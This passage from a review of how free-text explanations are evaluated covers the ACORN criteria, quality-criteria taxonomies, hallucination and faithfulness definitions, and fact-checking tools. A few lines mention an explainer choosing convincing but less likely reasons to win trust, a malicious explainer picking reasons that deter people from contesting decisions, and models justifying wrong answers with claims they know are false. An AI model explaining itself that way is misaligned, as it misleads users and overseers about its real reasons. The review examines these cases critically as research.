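Contrastiveness therefore helps minimality when there is one foil and can work against it when there are several. In a two-option question, a contrastive explanation can often be a single sentence. In a five-option question, an explanation that addresses all four wrong answers may seem padded, while one that addresses only the most tempting wrong answer may seem incomplete. A sensible compromise is to address the alternatives the reader might believe. But raters who score contrastiveness and minimality separately, as in ACORN, may have different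 alternatives in mind for each criterion.

Some evidence suggests that unnecessary information does harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about him made people's predictions less extreme in both cases, as if the hours mattered less. In a follow-up study, the effect disappeared when people learned that the facts had been chosen at random, so they had probably been assuming that the facts were there for a reason. Miller takes this as a warning against overloaded explanations. The participants were making predictions, not reading explanations, but ruling out three silly answers might similarly weaken the case against the tempting one.

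### Choosing causes for a listener conflicts with reporting all of them

David Lewis, another philosopher, describes a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car together. A mechanic might mention the tire and a police officer the driver, and both explanations would be good.

This kind of selection works because people share a lot of background knowledge. Miller discusses the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in 1986. Faulty seals explain the explosion better than oxygen in the atmosphere does, even though the oxygen was certainly a cause and the seals were only a likely one. Everybody knows that oxygen is present at every launch, so an explanation can leave it out without telling people any less.

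People don't have this background knowledge about a model. Suppose that a bird classifier relies heavily on lawns, because its training photographs usually showed both magpies and wagtails on grass. A good contrastive explanation of why it answered "magpie" rather than "wagtail" would mention only the bird's size, because the lawn made no difference to that choice. The lawn is always there, like the oxygen, but a developer who doesn't know about it needs to be told in order to understand why the system fails on magpies in trees.

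This conflicts with stricter definitions of faithfulness, such as Barez and colleagues', under which an explanation has to include every causally important factor. The answer about size correctly answers the question but leaves out a major influence on the model. One could judge completeness relative to the question, so that the explanation only has to include what made the difference between the fact and the foil. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't protect people who don't know enough to ask about lawns.

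An explainer may also choose causes for its own benefit. Miller says that if the aim is to make people trust a system, a less likely explanation that convinces them may sometimes be better. That would sacrifice factuality and faithfulness for plausibility. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a malicious explainer could pick reasons that discourage people from contesting a decision.

One of the review's few experiments on an actual machine learning system suggests that leaving things out causes problems even when nobody intends to mislead. Kulesza and colleagues showed people song recommendations with explanations that varied in how correct they were and how many of the underlying causes they covered. People understood the recommender best when the explanations were both correct and complete, though these took more effort than they seemed to be worth. Correct but incomplete explanations were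 the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. Complete but partly incorrect explanations gave people a better understanding than the incomplete ones did, but reduced their trust. The researchers advised designers to be sound, be complete and not overwhelm people, and Miller notes that the last conflicts with the other two.

In conversation, people can get around this by starting with a short answer and adding to it when asked. In Miller's imagined dialogue with an arthropod classifier, a user asks why an image is labelled a spider instead of a beetle and is told that the animal has eight legs. The user then asks how the system counted the legs, where it got the fact that spiders have eight, and why it didn't label the image an octopus. Each answer is brief, but together they explain much more about the system than the first alone. ACORN's raters see one text and can't ask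 questions, so they may mark an explanation as insufficient when the answer to one follow-up question would have supplied what was missing.

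## Surveys of text evaluation: what "fluent" and "informative" have been taken to mean

ACORN's criteria of fluency, information sufficiency and minimality come from research on natural language generation, which studies programs that write text such as weather forecasts, summaries and chatbot replies. Researchers in this field have asked people to rate machine-written text for decades, but they don't always agree on what these words mean.

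For *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) screened all 578 papers from the main natural language generation conferences between 2000 and 2019 and kept the 165 that reported an evaluation by people. Those papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single quality, and used 204 different names for the qualities. The papers did not define the quality in 279 of the evaluations, did not report the question that raters answered in 311, and did not name the quality in 98. Without a definition or a question, it's hard to know what a claim like "our system is more fluent" means.

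### How 204 names became 71 criteria

Two papers may use one name for different qualities, or different names for the same quality, so counting names doesn't show what people measured. Nine of the researchers therefore recorded each evaluation's name, definition and question to raters, if the paper gave them, and described in their own words what the evaluation actually assessed. The team then grouped evaluations that seemed to assess the same quality and gave each group a standard name, which left 71 criteria. For example, if a paper reported "fluency" but only asked raters about grammatical mistakes, the team classified its evaluation as grammaticality.

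"Fluency" is one of the most common names in the papers, but only 17 evaluations ended up in the fluency group, compared with 39 in the grammaticality group.

The method's weak point is its reliance on the annotators' judgment, since they often disagreed. In one test, all nine separately annotated ten papers from outside the survey. Their agreement about the criterion was 0.12 on Krippendorff's alpha, barely above chance. Working in pairs raised it to 0.19, and the five annotators whose choices best matched everyone else's reached 0.25. Those five agreed much more on plainer matters, such as the type of rating scale a paper used (0.64). The team revised its guidelines again before annotating the full set, but did not report a test of the final version.

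The disagreement comes partly from vague papers and partly from how agreement was scored. Annotators could assign several criteria to one evaluation, and the score depended on how much their choices overlapped. If one annotator chose grammaticality and fluency and another chose only grammaticality, this counted as half a disagreement.

Another team might therefore have counted 50 or 100 instead of 71. The broader finding doesn't depend on that figure, since counting missing definitions takes much less judgment. And if specialists who spend almost half an hour on a paper can't agree on what it measured, other readers probably can't either.

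### What people have meant by "fluency"

Howcroft and colleagues found 15 meanings of "fluency", more than for any other criterion name. Some papers used it to mean grammaticality, others readability or how human the text seemed, and many used it for a combination of qualities. One combination appears twice in their list, so the number may be 14. Some of the variety may also come from the annotators rather than the papers.

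"Informativeness" had four meanings. In some papers it meant the amount of information in a text, which is close to information sufficiency. In others it meant whether the text correctly conveyed its source material. A sentence that accurately reported the two numbers in a table would be informative in that sense, even if it contained almost nothing readers wanted to know.

Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, quote three papers from 2020 that all report results for fluency but differ in whether and how they define it. Yu and colleagues had people judge the fluency of questions and didn't define it further. Van de Cruys defined fluent text as "grammatical and syntactically well-formed". Pan and colleagues required text to be both grammatical and logical.

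To see how much this matters, suppose that raters compare two explanations of why a woman woke up:

- "Her husband was snoring. Snoring is loud. Loud noise wakes people."
- "Her husband's snoring was so quiet that it woke her at once."

Both explanations are grammatical, so they tie under Van de Cruys's definition. Under Pan's, the choppy explanation is more fluent because the other one makes no sense. Yu's raters would judge by how the text sounds, and many might prefer the smoother sentence about quiet snoring. A paper could report any of these results as a finding about fluency.

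More recent evaluations still define fluency in conflicting ways. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) defines fluent text as grammatical English and instructs raters to ignore an unfinished last sentence. The rubric in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) lowers the score for sentence fragments and errors in formatting and capitalization. An explanation that breaks off mid-sentence could therefore be rated fully fluent in the first study but not in the second.

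*DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) defines fluency as reading easily and sounding natural, without awkward phrases that suggest a machine or a non-native speaker. Correct but slightly foreign English might fail this test and pass the one for grammatical English. *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, has a broader fluency rubric that includes how well ideas connect and whether the text is too wordy, so fluency overlaps with minimality.

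Researchers may also be losing interest in fluency. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from thousands of conference papers published between 2020 and 2025. They found that human evaluations of dialogue systems now rely on fluency and informativeness much less than before, and suggested that this is because recent models are better at both. This explanation is more plausible for fluency than for informativeness, since a reply can be in perfect English and still tell the reader very little.

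### A taxonomy of quality criteria

Belz and colleagues wanted to give researchers a standard set of names and definitions. They revised the 71 criteria from the 2020 survey, added others they knew of, and then surveyed 120 newer papers from across language technology. The resulting Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy (QCET) has 114 criteria based on 933 evaluations.

One way to decide whether two evaluations assess the same criterion is to compare what each counts as a better system. In one study, eight people booked flights by talking to a program. In another, 200 people searched the web. Both studies timed their participants and counted a system as better if people finished faster with it, so both assessed the same criterion, task completion speed, despite very different tasks and numbers of participants.

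QCET classifies each criterion in three ways:

- **Frame of reference:** what the evaluator has to compare the output with. This can be nothing at all, the input, a target output such as a model answer, or something outside the system, such as a database or a user's task.
- **Type of quality:** correctness, goodness or feature. Correctness criteria are based on errors that someone can count. Goodness criteria also have a better and a worse end, but nobody can state exactly what a perfect output would be. For features, the better end depends on the purpose. For example, simpler sentences are better in a program that simplifies text but may be worse in one that writes stories.
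- **Aspect of quality:** form, content or both together.

The table shows the closest QCET entry for each quality criterion.

| Criterion | Closest QCET entry | Frame of reference | Type | Aspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency | Fluency | Output alone | Goodness | Both |
| Information sufficiency | Informativeness | Output alone | Goodness | Content |
| Minimality | Nonredundancy (content) | Output alone | Goodness | Content |
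| Factuality | Factual truth | Outside the system | Correctness | Content |
| Contrastiveness | No clear match | – | – | – |
| Faithfulness | Goodness as explanation of system behaviour (a poor match) | Outside the system | Goodness | Both |

In QCET, fluency means how well a text flows and is separate from grammaticality, coherence and readability. Belz and colleagues note that very short, repetitive sentences can be highly readable without being fluent, as in the choppy explanation about snoring.

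Nonredundancy covers repetition and excessive detail. Its example is someone who closes a door "using the doorhandle which was affixed to the door". It is less clear whether the criterion also covers irrelevant facts, like the number of legs on ACORN's mouse. QCET's separate entry for relevance to the input may fit those better.

Factual truth is the closest match in the table. QCET distinguishes it from accuracy relative to a given source, which an evaluator can check without asking whether the source is right. But factual truth overlaps with semantic correctness, which covers logic and common knowledge and can be judged from the output alone. For example, one explanation in *Acorn* claims that humans are the only creatures known to have two hearts. This is factually wrong and contradicts common knowledge, so it could go under either entry, as could probably many false explanations about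 everyday life.

Contrastiveness would need the input as its frame of reference, because the alternatives are in the question. The nearest QCET entry of that kind is quality as an explanation of the input, and its example is a study that checked whether explanations of computer code covered every part of the code. An explanation could cover every part of a question without saying why the other options are wrong. Still, the lack of a good match doesn't count against contrastiveness, because Belz and colleagues set out to describe what researchers already measure and designed QCET so that others could add to it. Yang and colleagues had to add six entries when they used an earlier version to sort the criteria in their own survey.

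Label support could fit two categories, depending on which label is used. Comparing the explanation with the model's own answer tests the output's internal consistency, while comparing it with the gold label tests it against a target output.

### Enough information for whom?

Belz and colleagues note that "informativeness" can mean either density or sufficiency, so a rating of informativeness may not measure information sufficiency. A text is dense if it conveys a lot of information in few words, and sufficient if it provides the right level of information for a given scenario. An evaluator may be able to judge density from the text alone, but not sufficiency, because that depends on who will read the text and what they already know.

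In their own example, Nancy Green had a program write genetic counselling texts for lay readers, asked students to edit the texts until they provided the right level of information, and measured the amount of editing. The students could judge that level only by thinking about the readers, who are outside the system.

The amount of information behaves like a feature, since neither more nor less is always better. In the 2020 survey, Howcroft and colleagues define information content as ranging from "too much" to "not enough". The best amount depends on the reader, as does the best level of complexity. "Snoring is loud" may be all an adult needs to understand why a woman woke up, but a small child may also need to be told what snoring is.

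QCET treats a very similar quality, specificity relative to the input, as a feature. It covers whether an answer is specific enough for the question.

No reader wants an explanation that tells them too little, so an evaluation can treat sufficiency as an aspect of quality, as long as it specifies the reader and doesn't assume that more information is always better.

ACORN's scale does not fully meet this condition. It rates new information from 0 (none) to 3 ("ample"), so "ample" scores higher than "sufficient" (2), although a reader who already has enough may gain nothing from more. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If one rater chooses "some" (1) and another chooses "ample" (3), the average is 2, which looks like agreement that the explanation is sufficient even though the first rater thought it wasn't.

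### Why faithfulness doesn't fit

Faithfulness requires comparing an explanation with the process inside the model, and none of QCET's four frames of reference allows this. Three of them, the text, the input and the target output, don't show how the model reached its answer, and the fourth covers only things outside the system.

The nearest entry is goodness as an explanation of system behaviour. Belz and colleagues say that it includes how well a system can explain the evidence on which it rejected someone for a job or a loan, but they define a better explanation as one that better helps the user understand the system. Their example is a study in which people rated whether an underwater robot's explanations would be worth reading to understand what the robot was doing.

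People might give high ratings to a clear explanation that was completely wrong about the robot. Jacovi and Goldberg raised this problem about asking people to judge faithfulness. A researcher could do better by testing whether users understand the robot correctly, but QCET's definition doesn't require this.

The taxonomy probably leaves out faithfulness because it draws on evaluations of text such as summaries and translations. Most people who read these want to know whether they are good and don't care how the program produced them, so researchers have little reason to measure faithfulness. Adding it would require a fifth frame of reference for the system's internal process.

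### What ACORN left out

*Acorn* covers the surface of the text with a single yes-or-no question about whether the explanation is well written, which the paper defines as coherent, grammatically correct and fluent. In QCET these are three separate criteria, and coherence is mainly about content. Individually perfect sentences may be incoherent together if their order is confusing.

A "no" is hard to use because it can mean either that the grammar is bad or that the ideas don't follow from each other. A developer can fix bad grammar by having another program correct the sentences, as was done for some of ACORN's explanations, but that wouldn't help with the second problem.

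Questions that combine two or more criteria may also lead to more disagreement, because raters can weight each criterion differently. Howcroft and colleagues cite evidence of this, and found 50 such questions in their survey. This could be one reason ACORN's raters agreed so little on whether explanations were well written, although it can't be the only one, since people also disagree about style.

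The question about unnecessary information also combines several faults. *Rubrik's Cube* distinguishes repetitive sentences, off-topic sentences and sentences that the reader doesn't need in order to understand the answer. It counts restating the question as repetition, so the two schemes can give different results. For example, one ACORN question asks what kind of driving leads to accidents. The answer is "dangerous", and the explanation is "Driving dangerously creates accidents." ACORN's raters said that the explanation had no unnecessary information, and gave it 4 stars on average. Under the definition in *Rubrik's Cube*, the whole explanation is redundant. ACORN's rating for new information does reflect this fault, as the explanation averaged only 0.6.

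ACORN has no separate question for some common criteria. Usefulness for a task tied with grammaticality as the most common criterion in the 2020 survey, with 39 evaluations each. Understandability had 30 and clarity had 17. An explanation could be grammatical, coherent and fluent but full of terms the reader doesn't know. A rater could lower the overall star rating for this, but other people couldn't tell why.

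A short list was more practical because ACORN already required 140,000 ratings, and splitting "well-written" into three questions would have added another 35,000. Splitting it for a few hundred explanations might still have been worthwhile, to see which of the three qualities raters were responding to.

### Four lists compared

Researchers who evaluate explanations have adapted these criteria in different ways. The table compares ACORN with three other lists. ECQA, a 2021 dataset by Shourya Aggarwal and colleagues, contains explanations of answers to everyday multiple-choice questions. Miruna Clinciu and colleagues studied explanations of diagrams that show how events affect each other's probability, also in 2021. Both entries come from the summary in *Acorn*, and the rows are approximate because criteria with similar names can have different definitions.

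| | ECQA | Clinciu and colleagues | *Rubrik's Cube* | ACORN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency and clarity | Coherent | Clarity | Grammaticality, word choice, cohesion, coherence | Well-written |
| Information sufficiency | Complete, comprehensive | Informativeness | No direct match; checks for a reason and evidence | New information |
| Minimality | Minimal | – | Conciseness | Unnecessary information |
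| Factuality | – | – | No direct match; plausibility of evidence | Factual |
| Contrastiveness | Refutation | – | – | Contrastive |
| Faithfulness | – | – | – | No direct match; label support |
| Other | – | – | Appropriateness, stance clarity | Related, overall rating |

An earlier list by Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues (2022) is closer to ACORN's. It includes factuality, new information and label support, but has grammar as a separate criterion.

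*Rubrik's Cube* has no fluency criterion. One was considered, but its definition overlapped with grammaticality and conciseness, and each criterion was meant to cover a single quality, which makes low scores easier to interpret. However, grammaticality and conciseness don't capture how well a text flows, so graders would have to assess choppy writing under cohesion or word choice.

*Rubrik's Cube* also rejected clarity, because the definitions in the work it reviewed were too vague. Howcroft and colleagues had found that researchers used "clarity" fairly consistently, with only 4 meanings compared with 15 for "fluency". But the two teams read different literatures. The search for *Rubrik's Cube* began with research on student essays, where clarity often refers to how clearly the writer states a position.

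Graders using *Rubrik's Cube* check an explanation for certain parts rather than judging whether it gives enough information. To count as a commentary, an explanation must state a choice and give a reason, and to count as a justification, it must also give evidence. These parts are probably easier to judge, but an explanation can include all of them and still leave out a fact that a particular reader needs.

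Only ACORN asks raters directly whether an explanation is true. *Rubrik's Cube* states that its rubric isn't intended to assess truth. Under its plausibility criterion, graders judge whether the evidence fits with human reasoning and general knowledge. They would catch the claim that humans have two hearts, but might miss a believable mistake about an unfamiliar subject.

None of the four lists has a direct criterion for faithfulness. *Rubrik's Cube* leaves out fidelity and transparency because they concern the internal workings of AI models and are too specific for a general-purpose rubric. This omission makes sense because the rubric also covers explanations written by people.

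## Hallucination research: true statements, supported statements and faithful ones

ACORN's raters judged whether the facts stated in an explanation are generally true. This criterion comes from research on hallucination, which Rawte, Sheth and Das (2023) define in *A Survey of Hallucination in "Large" Foundation Models* as generating content that "strays from factual reality or includes fabricated information". By that definition, hallucination is roughly a lack of factuality. But the word originally meant something else, and researchers still use it for several different faults.

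### Contradicting a source and adding to it

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term back to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence, whether or not the translation was true.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, applied the idea to summaries. They had trained annotators compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles with the articles themselves, and distinguished two faults:

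- Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent information from the article. In one article, Sadiq Khan was the likely main rival of Zac Goldsmith in the race for mayor of London. One system's summary called Khan a former mayor.
- Extrinsic hallucinations add information that readers can't infer from the article. Another system's summary of the same article called Goldsmith "Nigel".

Later papers often simplify the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. In *HAD* (2025), for example, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one can't be verified from the source.

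An extrinsic hallucination can be true. The article about Goldsmith did not include the year of the election, but the journalist's summary and one of the systems' summaries both correctly added "2016". Maynez and colleagues called true additions "factual hallucinations" and argued that they are acceptable if they make the summary better. However, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were wrong. Those systems are now very old, so we can infer little about current models from this figure.

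The purpose of an explanation is usually to add information. In one ACORN question, a man had mosquito bites, and the possible causes are that he fell asleep on his couch or went camping in the woods. One explanation adds that mosquitoes are common in wooded areas and rare indoors. Neither fact is in the question, so both would be extrinsic hallucinations by the standard for summaries. ACORN's raters gave the explanation 5 stars and the highest rating for new information.

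The same sentence can therefore count both for and against an explanation when an evaluation borrows criteria from both traditions. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, rate explanations on 12 attributes, including "informativeness", which is whether the explanation adds meaningful and relevant details, and "hallucination", which is whether it introduces information that isn't in the source or context. The fact about woods and mosquitoes would count in the explanation's favour on informativeness and against it on hallucination.

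Contradicting the source is more often a fault, but not always. Liu and colleagues imagine a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher might not, because it's true. Liu and colleagues suggest specifying, for every evaluation, what counts as the truth and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

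Explanations for ACORN's questions would have to be checked against both the question and the real world. An explanation can't deny that the man had mosquito bites, because that is given in the question's story, but any claim it makes about where mosquitoes live has to be true in the real world.

### The definition is still unsettled

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, separate hallucination from factuality. To identify hallucinations, they compare a model's output with its input and training data rather than with the world. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks it in December 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The answer "Tokyo, in 2021" is wrong, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but Bang and colleagues don't count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. Conversely, if a document says that the 2024 Games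 took place in Cape Town and a user asks where the document says they were held, the answer "Paris" is factually correct but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

Bang and colleagues change the meaning of "extrinsic" from unsupported by the source document, as it was used in 2020, to unsupported by the training data. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, so they test models on Wikipedia, which they assume most models have seen.

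Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states with confidence, because a wrong answer that comes with "I'm not sure" at least warns the reader. They examined papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

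Published hallucination rates therefore need careful reading because tests differ in which errors they count. If a model gives ten wrong answers but says "I'm not sure" with four of them, it has ten hallucinations under a test that counts every error and six under one that counts only confident errors.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

The word "faithful" causes more trouble, because researchers use it for three different questions about a statement:

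- Is it true? This is factuality.
- Does the source support it? This is source consistency, and the evaluator has to look at the document or data that the model was working from.
- Does it report the model's reasons? This is faithfulness in the sense that Jacovi and Goldberg defined.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) conflates truth with support by describing hallucination as "unfaithful information that is not fully grounded or verifiable". *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "faithfulness hallucination" for text that is inconsistent with the prompt, the context or logical reasoning. Neither usage concerns how the model reached its answer.

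Research on explanations mixes these different meanings, which causes confusion. Li and colleagues define faithfulness as whether an explanation is supported by "the model's actual computation or the provided evidence", which combines two separate questions. If a model guessed an answer and then wrote an explanation that fit the evidence, the explanation would count as faithful even though it omitted the guess. The three people and the language models that scored the explanations could compare them with the evidence but could not see the computation. Li and colleagues also list source consistency and correctness as separate attributes, so their "faithfulness" probably overlaps with both.

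Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) use "faithful" in two senses in consecutive sentences of *LExT*, a framework for scoring medical explanations. They first want faithful explanations to be "firmly rooted" in their context, then cite the definition of faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

The confusion affects what Shailya and colleagues measure. For one of their three faithfulness scores, they ask the model which five keywords matter most, delete those words from the input, and see whether the model now says that it doesn't have enough information. This could show whether the model depends on the words it listed, but it doesn't test the explanation. It also penalises a model that can answer from general medical knowledge, even if its explanation truthfully says it did so. And a model that says "unknown" to everything would get full marks. They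 noticed something like this with Meditron, a medical model, which scored 0.59 on one of the two datasets partly because it tended to answer "unknown" by default.

A simple remedy is to treat a criterion as new whenever the task changes. For their automatic evaluator in *OPENLGAUGE*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025) treat the coherence of a summary and the coherence of a conversational reply as different criteria, because the parts of a summary have to fit together while a reply has to fit what came before. The faithfulness of a summary and the faithfulness of an explanation should likewise be separate criteria.

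### An explanation can be false and faithful

Suppose a model is asked whether Rome or New York is farther north. It correctly answers "Rome" and gives one of two explanations. The examples in the table and the model's real reasons are both invented. In an actual model, nobody could simply look up the real reasons.

| Invented explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True: "Rome is at about 42 degrees north and New York is at about 41." | The model compared the latitudes. | The model picked Rome because it was the first option. |
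| False: "Rome has colder winters than New York." | The model believed this and inferred that Rome is farther north. | The model picked Rome because it was the first option. |

The answer is right in all four cells, so checking it doesn't distinguish them. Source consistency is a separate criterion. If the user had supplied a faulty atlas that put Rome at 38 degrees, the sentence about latitudes would contradict the source but still be true, and it could still be faithful.

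Factuality and faithfulness conflict when a model relies on a false belief. If it chose Rome because it thought that Roman winters were colder, a faithful explanation has to report that belief. If a developer then trained the model to give true explanations without changing how it picks its answers, it might learn to mention latitudes instead, which would be true but unfaithful. Its factuality score would go up, but the developer would lose the evidence that the model confuses climate with latitude, and the same confusion could lead to a wrong answer about another pair of cities.

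One way to resolve the conflict is to require the explanation to present the belief as the model's own, as in "I chose Rome because I took its winters to be colder than New York's." This sentence is true if the model relied on that belief, even though the belief is false. However, this approach has a drawback.

Sentences like this are true exactly when they are faithful, because they make a claim about the model. No encyclopedia can confirm or refute that claim, so a model could avoid fact-checking by putting "I took it that" in front of everything. To prevent this, an evaluator would have to check both whether Roman winters are colder and whether the model relied on that belief. Liu and colleagues similarly say that evaluators shouldn't treat the hedged claim "X is likely true" as if it were "X is true", and should mark claims they can't evaluate as unknown.

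The sentence is also less useful to someone who wants to learn about geography, because a report of what the model believed gives them little reason to accept the answer. The model can't identify which of its beliefs are false, so it would have to phrase all of them this way, which would make its explanations somewhat less minimal and less fluent.

This tradeoff might be reasonable when someone is auditing a model, but probably not when a student is using it to learn. In either case, the evaluation should keep the two scores separate.

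### Does the model believe what it says?

A false explanation can also be unfaithful. Rawte and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues, who built three question sets on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with at least one false statement. Zhang and colleagues hypothesised that models sometimes justify an earlier mistake with claims that they can identify as false when asked about them separately. If so, the model probably produced the false claim to justify its answer, and the explanation is neither true nor faithful.

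But a model that recognises a claim as false in one conversation may still have relied on it in another. People make this kind of mistake too. Many will say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. Kim and colleagues call the equivalent in language models a "semantic illusion". They asked models the same question in up to 30 different wordings, and also varied the instructions and the settings for generating text. They counted an error as a semantic illusion if the model answered correctly under any of these conditions, and as a "confabulation" if it was confidently wrong every time. A confabulation suggests that the model lacks the knowledge or can't retrieve it.

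This is a practical test, but it doesn't settle what a model believes. For the typical semantic illusion, the two main models gave the right answer for 17% and 13% of the wordings. One right answer is enough to classify an error as a semantic illusion, so some of these right answers may have been lucky guesses. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that testing more rewordings can change the classification from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse. When a model gives the wrong answer five times out of six, "I believed that..." may describe what happened on one occasion, but it suggests a more settled view than the model has.

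### Checking one claim at a time

Factuality is easier to measure, at least in principle. The usual method is to split a text into single claims, look for evidence on each, and count the claims that the evidence supports. *FactCorrector* (2026) defines such a claim as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. If a text contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, its factual precision is S/T.

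The explanation about mosquitoes shows how this would work. We could split it into four claims:

- Someone asleep on a couch is indoors.
- Mosquitoes are rare indoors.
- Mosquitoes are common in wooded areas.
- The man was more likely to have been camping.

Suppose a web search supports the two claims about mosquitoes but finds nothing on the claims about the couch and the man. The precision is then 2/4, or 50%. If the checker first discards those last two claims because nobody could look them up, the same explanation has a precision of 2/2, or 100%.

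Existing checkers differ in which claims they check. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) describe three of them in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* FActScore (2023) splits biographies into claims and checks all of them. SAFE (2024) handles other subjects, searches the web and tries to drop irrelevant claims. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims.

These tools check each claim largely in isolation, so they run many overlapping searches. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a more recent checker, groups related claims, searches only when it isn't confident, and reuses what it finds. The table compares the version built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with other checkers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of texts whose claims people labelled as supported or unsupported. Macro-F1 averages a score for identifying supported claims and a score for identifying unsupported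 ones, so a checker can't score well by labelling every claim as supported. The number of searches is averaged over this benchmark and one other.

| Checker | Searches per text | Macro-F1 (%) | Unsupported claims accepted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47.4 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1 |
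| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9 |

EAVer has the best scores here, but it still accepts more than a third of the unsupported claims. On the other benchmark it accepts 42%, slightly more than the rival checker VeriFastScore (38%). EAVer also makes mistakes when splitting the text into claims, and its score for finding the same claims as the human annotators is about 74%.

A high score can also be misleading. Amatya and colleagues point out that these checkers give credit for any supported claim, relevant or not. They found that 36% of the biographies written by a model trained with a reward for supported claims contained true but irrelevant claims. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points across all the training methods that produced long answers. Changing the source of evidence or the model that judged it affected the scores more than any of the five training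 methods they compared.

ACORN has the same gap, since its raters were supposed to judge whether statements were true regardless of relevance. This is fine as long as people read the factuality rating together with the separate ratings for relevance and unnecessary information.

Measuring how uncertain the model was, for example by checking whether it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, would take less work than checking its statements against evidence. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 measures of uncertainty on three older open models and found that their relationship with hallucination varied widely and was often weak. Such measures also miss errors the model is sure of, such as a confident claim that Rome has colder winters.

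### Generalisations, and explanations with nothing to check

Researchers developed claim checking for biographies and similar texts, which are full of names and dates. Explanations of everyday events mostly consist of generalisations, which are harder to check because they have exceptions. For example, mosquitoes are rare inside some houses and common inside others. Many explanations also use "can", as in ACORN's example that watching a horror movie can make it difficult to fall asleep. This is true if it has ever happened to anyone, so a search will nearly always find support for it, but that support is little evidence that the movie was the likely cause.

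People have to be charitable when they judge such statements. One ACORN question asks why someone refilled a water bottle. According to the explanation, water kept in the fridge wouldn't need refilling, and most raters accepted this as factual. Taken literally, it's false, because people drink water from the fridge, but the raters may have understood it to mean that putting a bottle in the fridge doesn't empty it. Another rater could reasonably take it literally, which may partly explain why agreement on factuality was only moderate.

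Some explanations contain no facts to check. One ACORN explanation of why a shirt no longer had a hole in it reads only "I desire to look good." The raters marked it "N/A" for factuality, as they did with 10% of the explanations. They judged 84% to be factual and 4% not to be, so about 95% of the explanations that stated any facts were judged factual.

There is no standard way to score explanations that make no checkable claims. Their factual precision is zero divided by zero, which Amatya and colleagues count as zero, as if everything in the text were unsupported. In its table of averages, *Acorn* counts a factual explanation as 1, a false one as 0 and "N/A" as -1, so an explanation with nothing to check lowers the average more than a false one.

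This can reverse a comparison. The table includes 500 explanations from ECQA and 500 from CoS-E, an older crowd-written collection. The averages and standard deviations of their factuality scores imply that about 9% of the ECQA explanations were false, compared with only about 4% of those from CoS-E. Yet CoS-E's average score is far lower, at 0.23 compared with 0.90 for ECQA, because roughly 36% of its explanations had nothing to check.

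## Crowdsourced ratings: what people reward in an explanation

When people rate explanations both overall and on separate criteria, researchers can check which criteria are associated with a good overall rating. Two studies did this with crowd workers, and their results seem to conflict on the importance of new information, the criterion closest to information sufficiency. In the earlier study, ratings for new information were almost unrelated to whether people found an explanation acceptable, while in ACORN they mattered more to the overall rating than all the other criteria combined.

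### Separating the explanation from the answer

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations from GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, with explanations by crowd workers. The human explanations came from three collections. CoS-E and ECQA contain explanations of answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. e-SNLI contains explanations of why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study used 250 items from each collection, and three raters compared each pair.

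Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the gold label to explain, then showed raters that label and asked them to treat it as correct even if they disagreed. They hid the other options to make this easier. In pilot studies, the researchers had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer it supported. Earlier studies avoided this problem by using only explanations of answers that the model got right, but those may be better than the model's explanations usually are.

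The table shows the percentage of ratings that favoured GPT-3's explanation, then the percentage that favoured the person's. The rest were ties. GPT-3's prompt included example explanations written by either the crowd workers or the researchers. In the last column, a filter model also picked the best of five GPT-3 explanations. It was trained on other people's ratings of whether explanations were acceptable.

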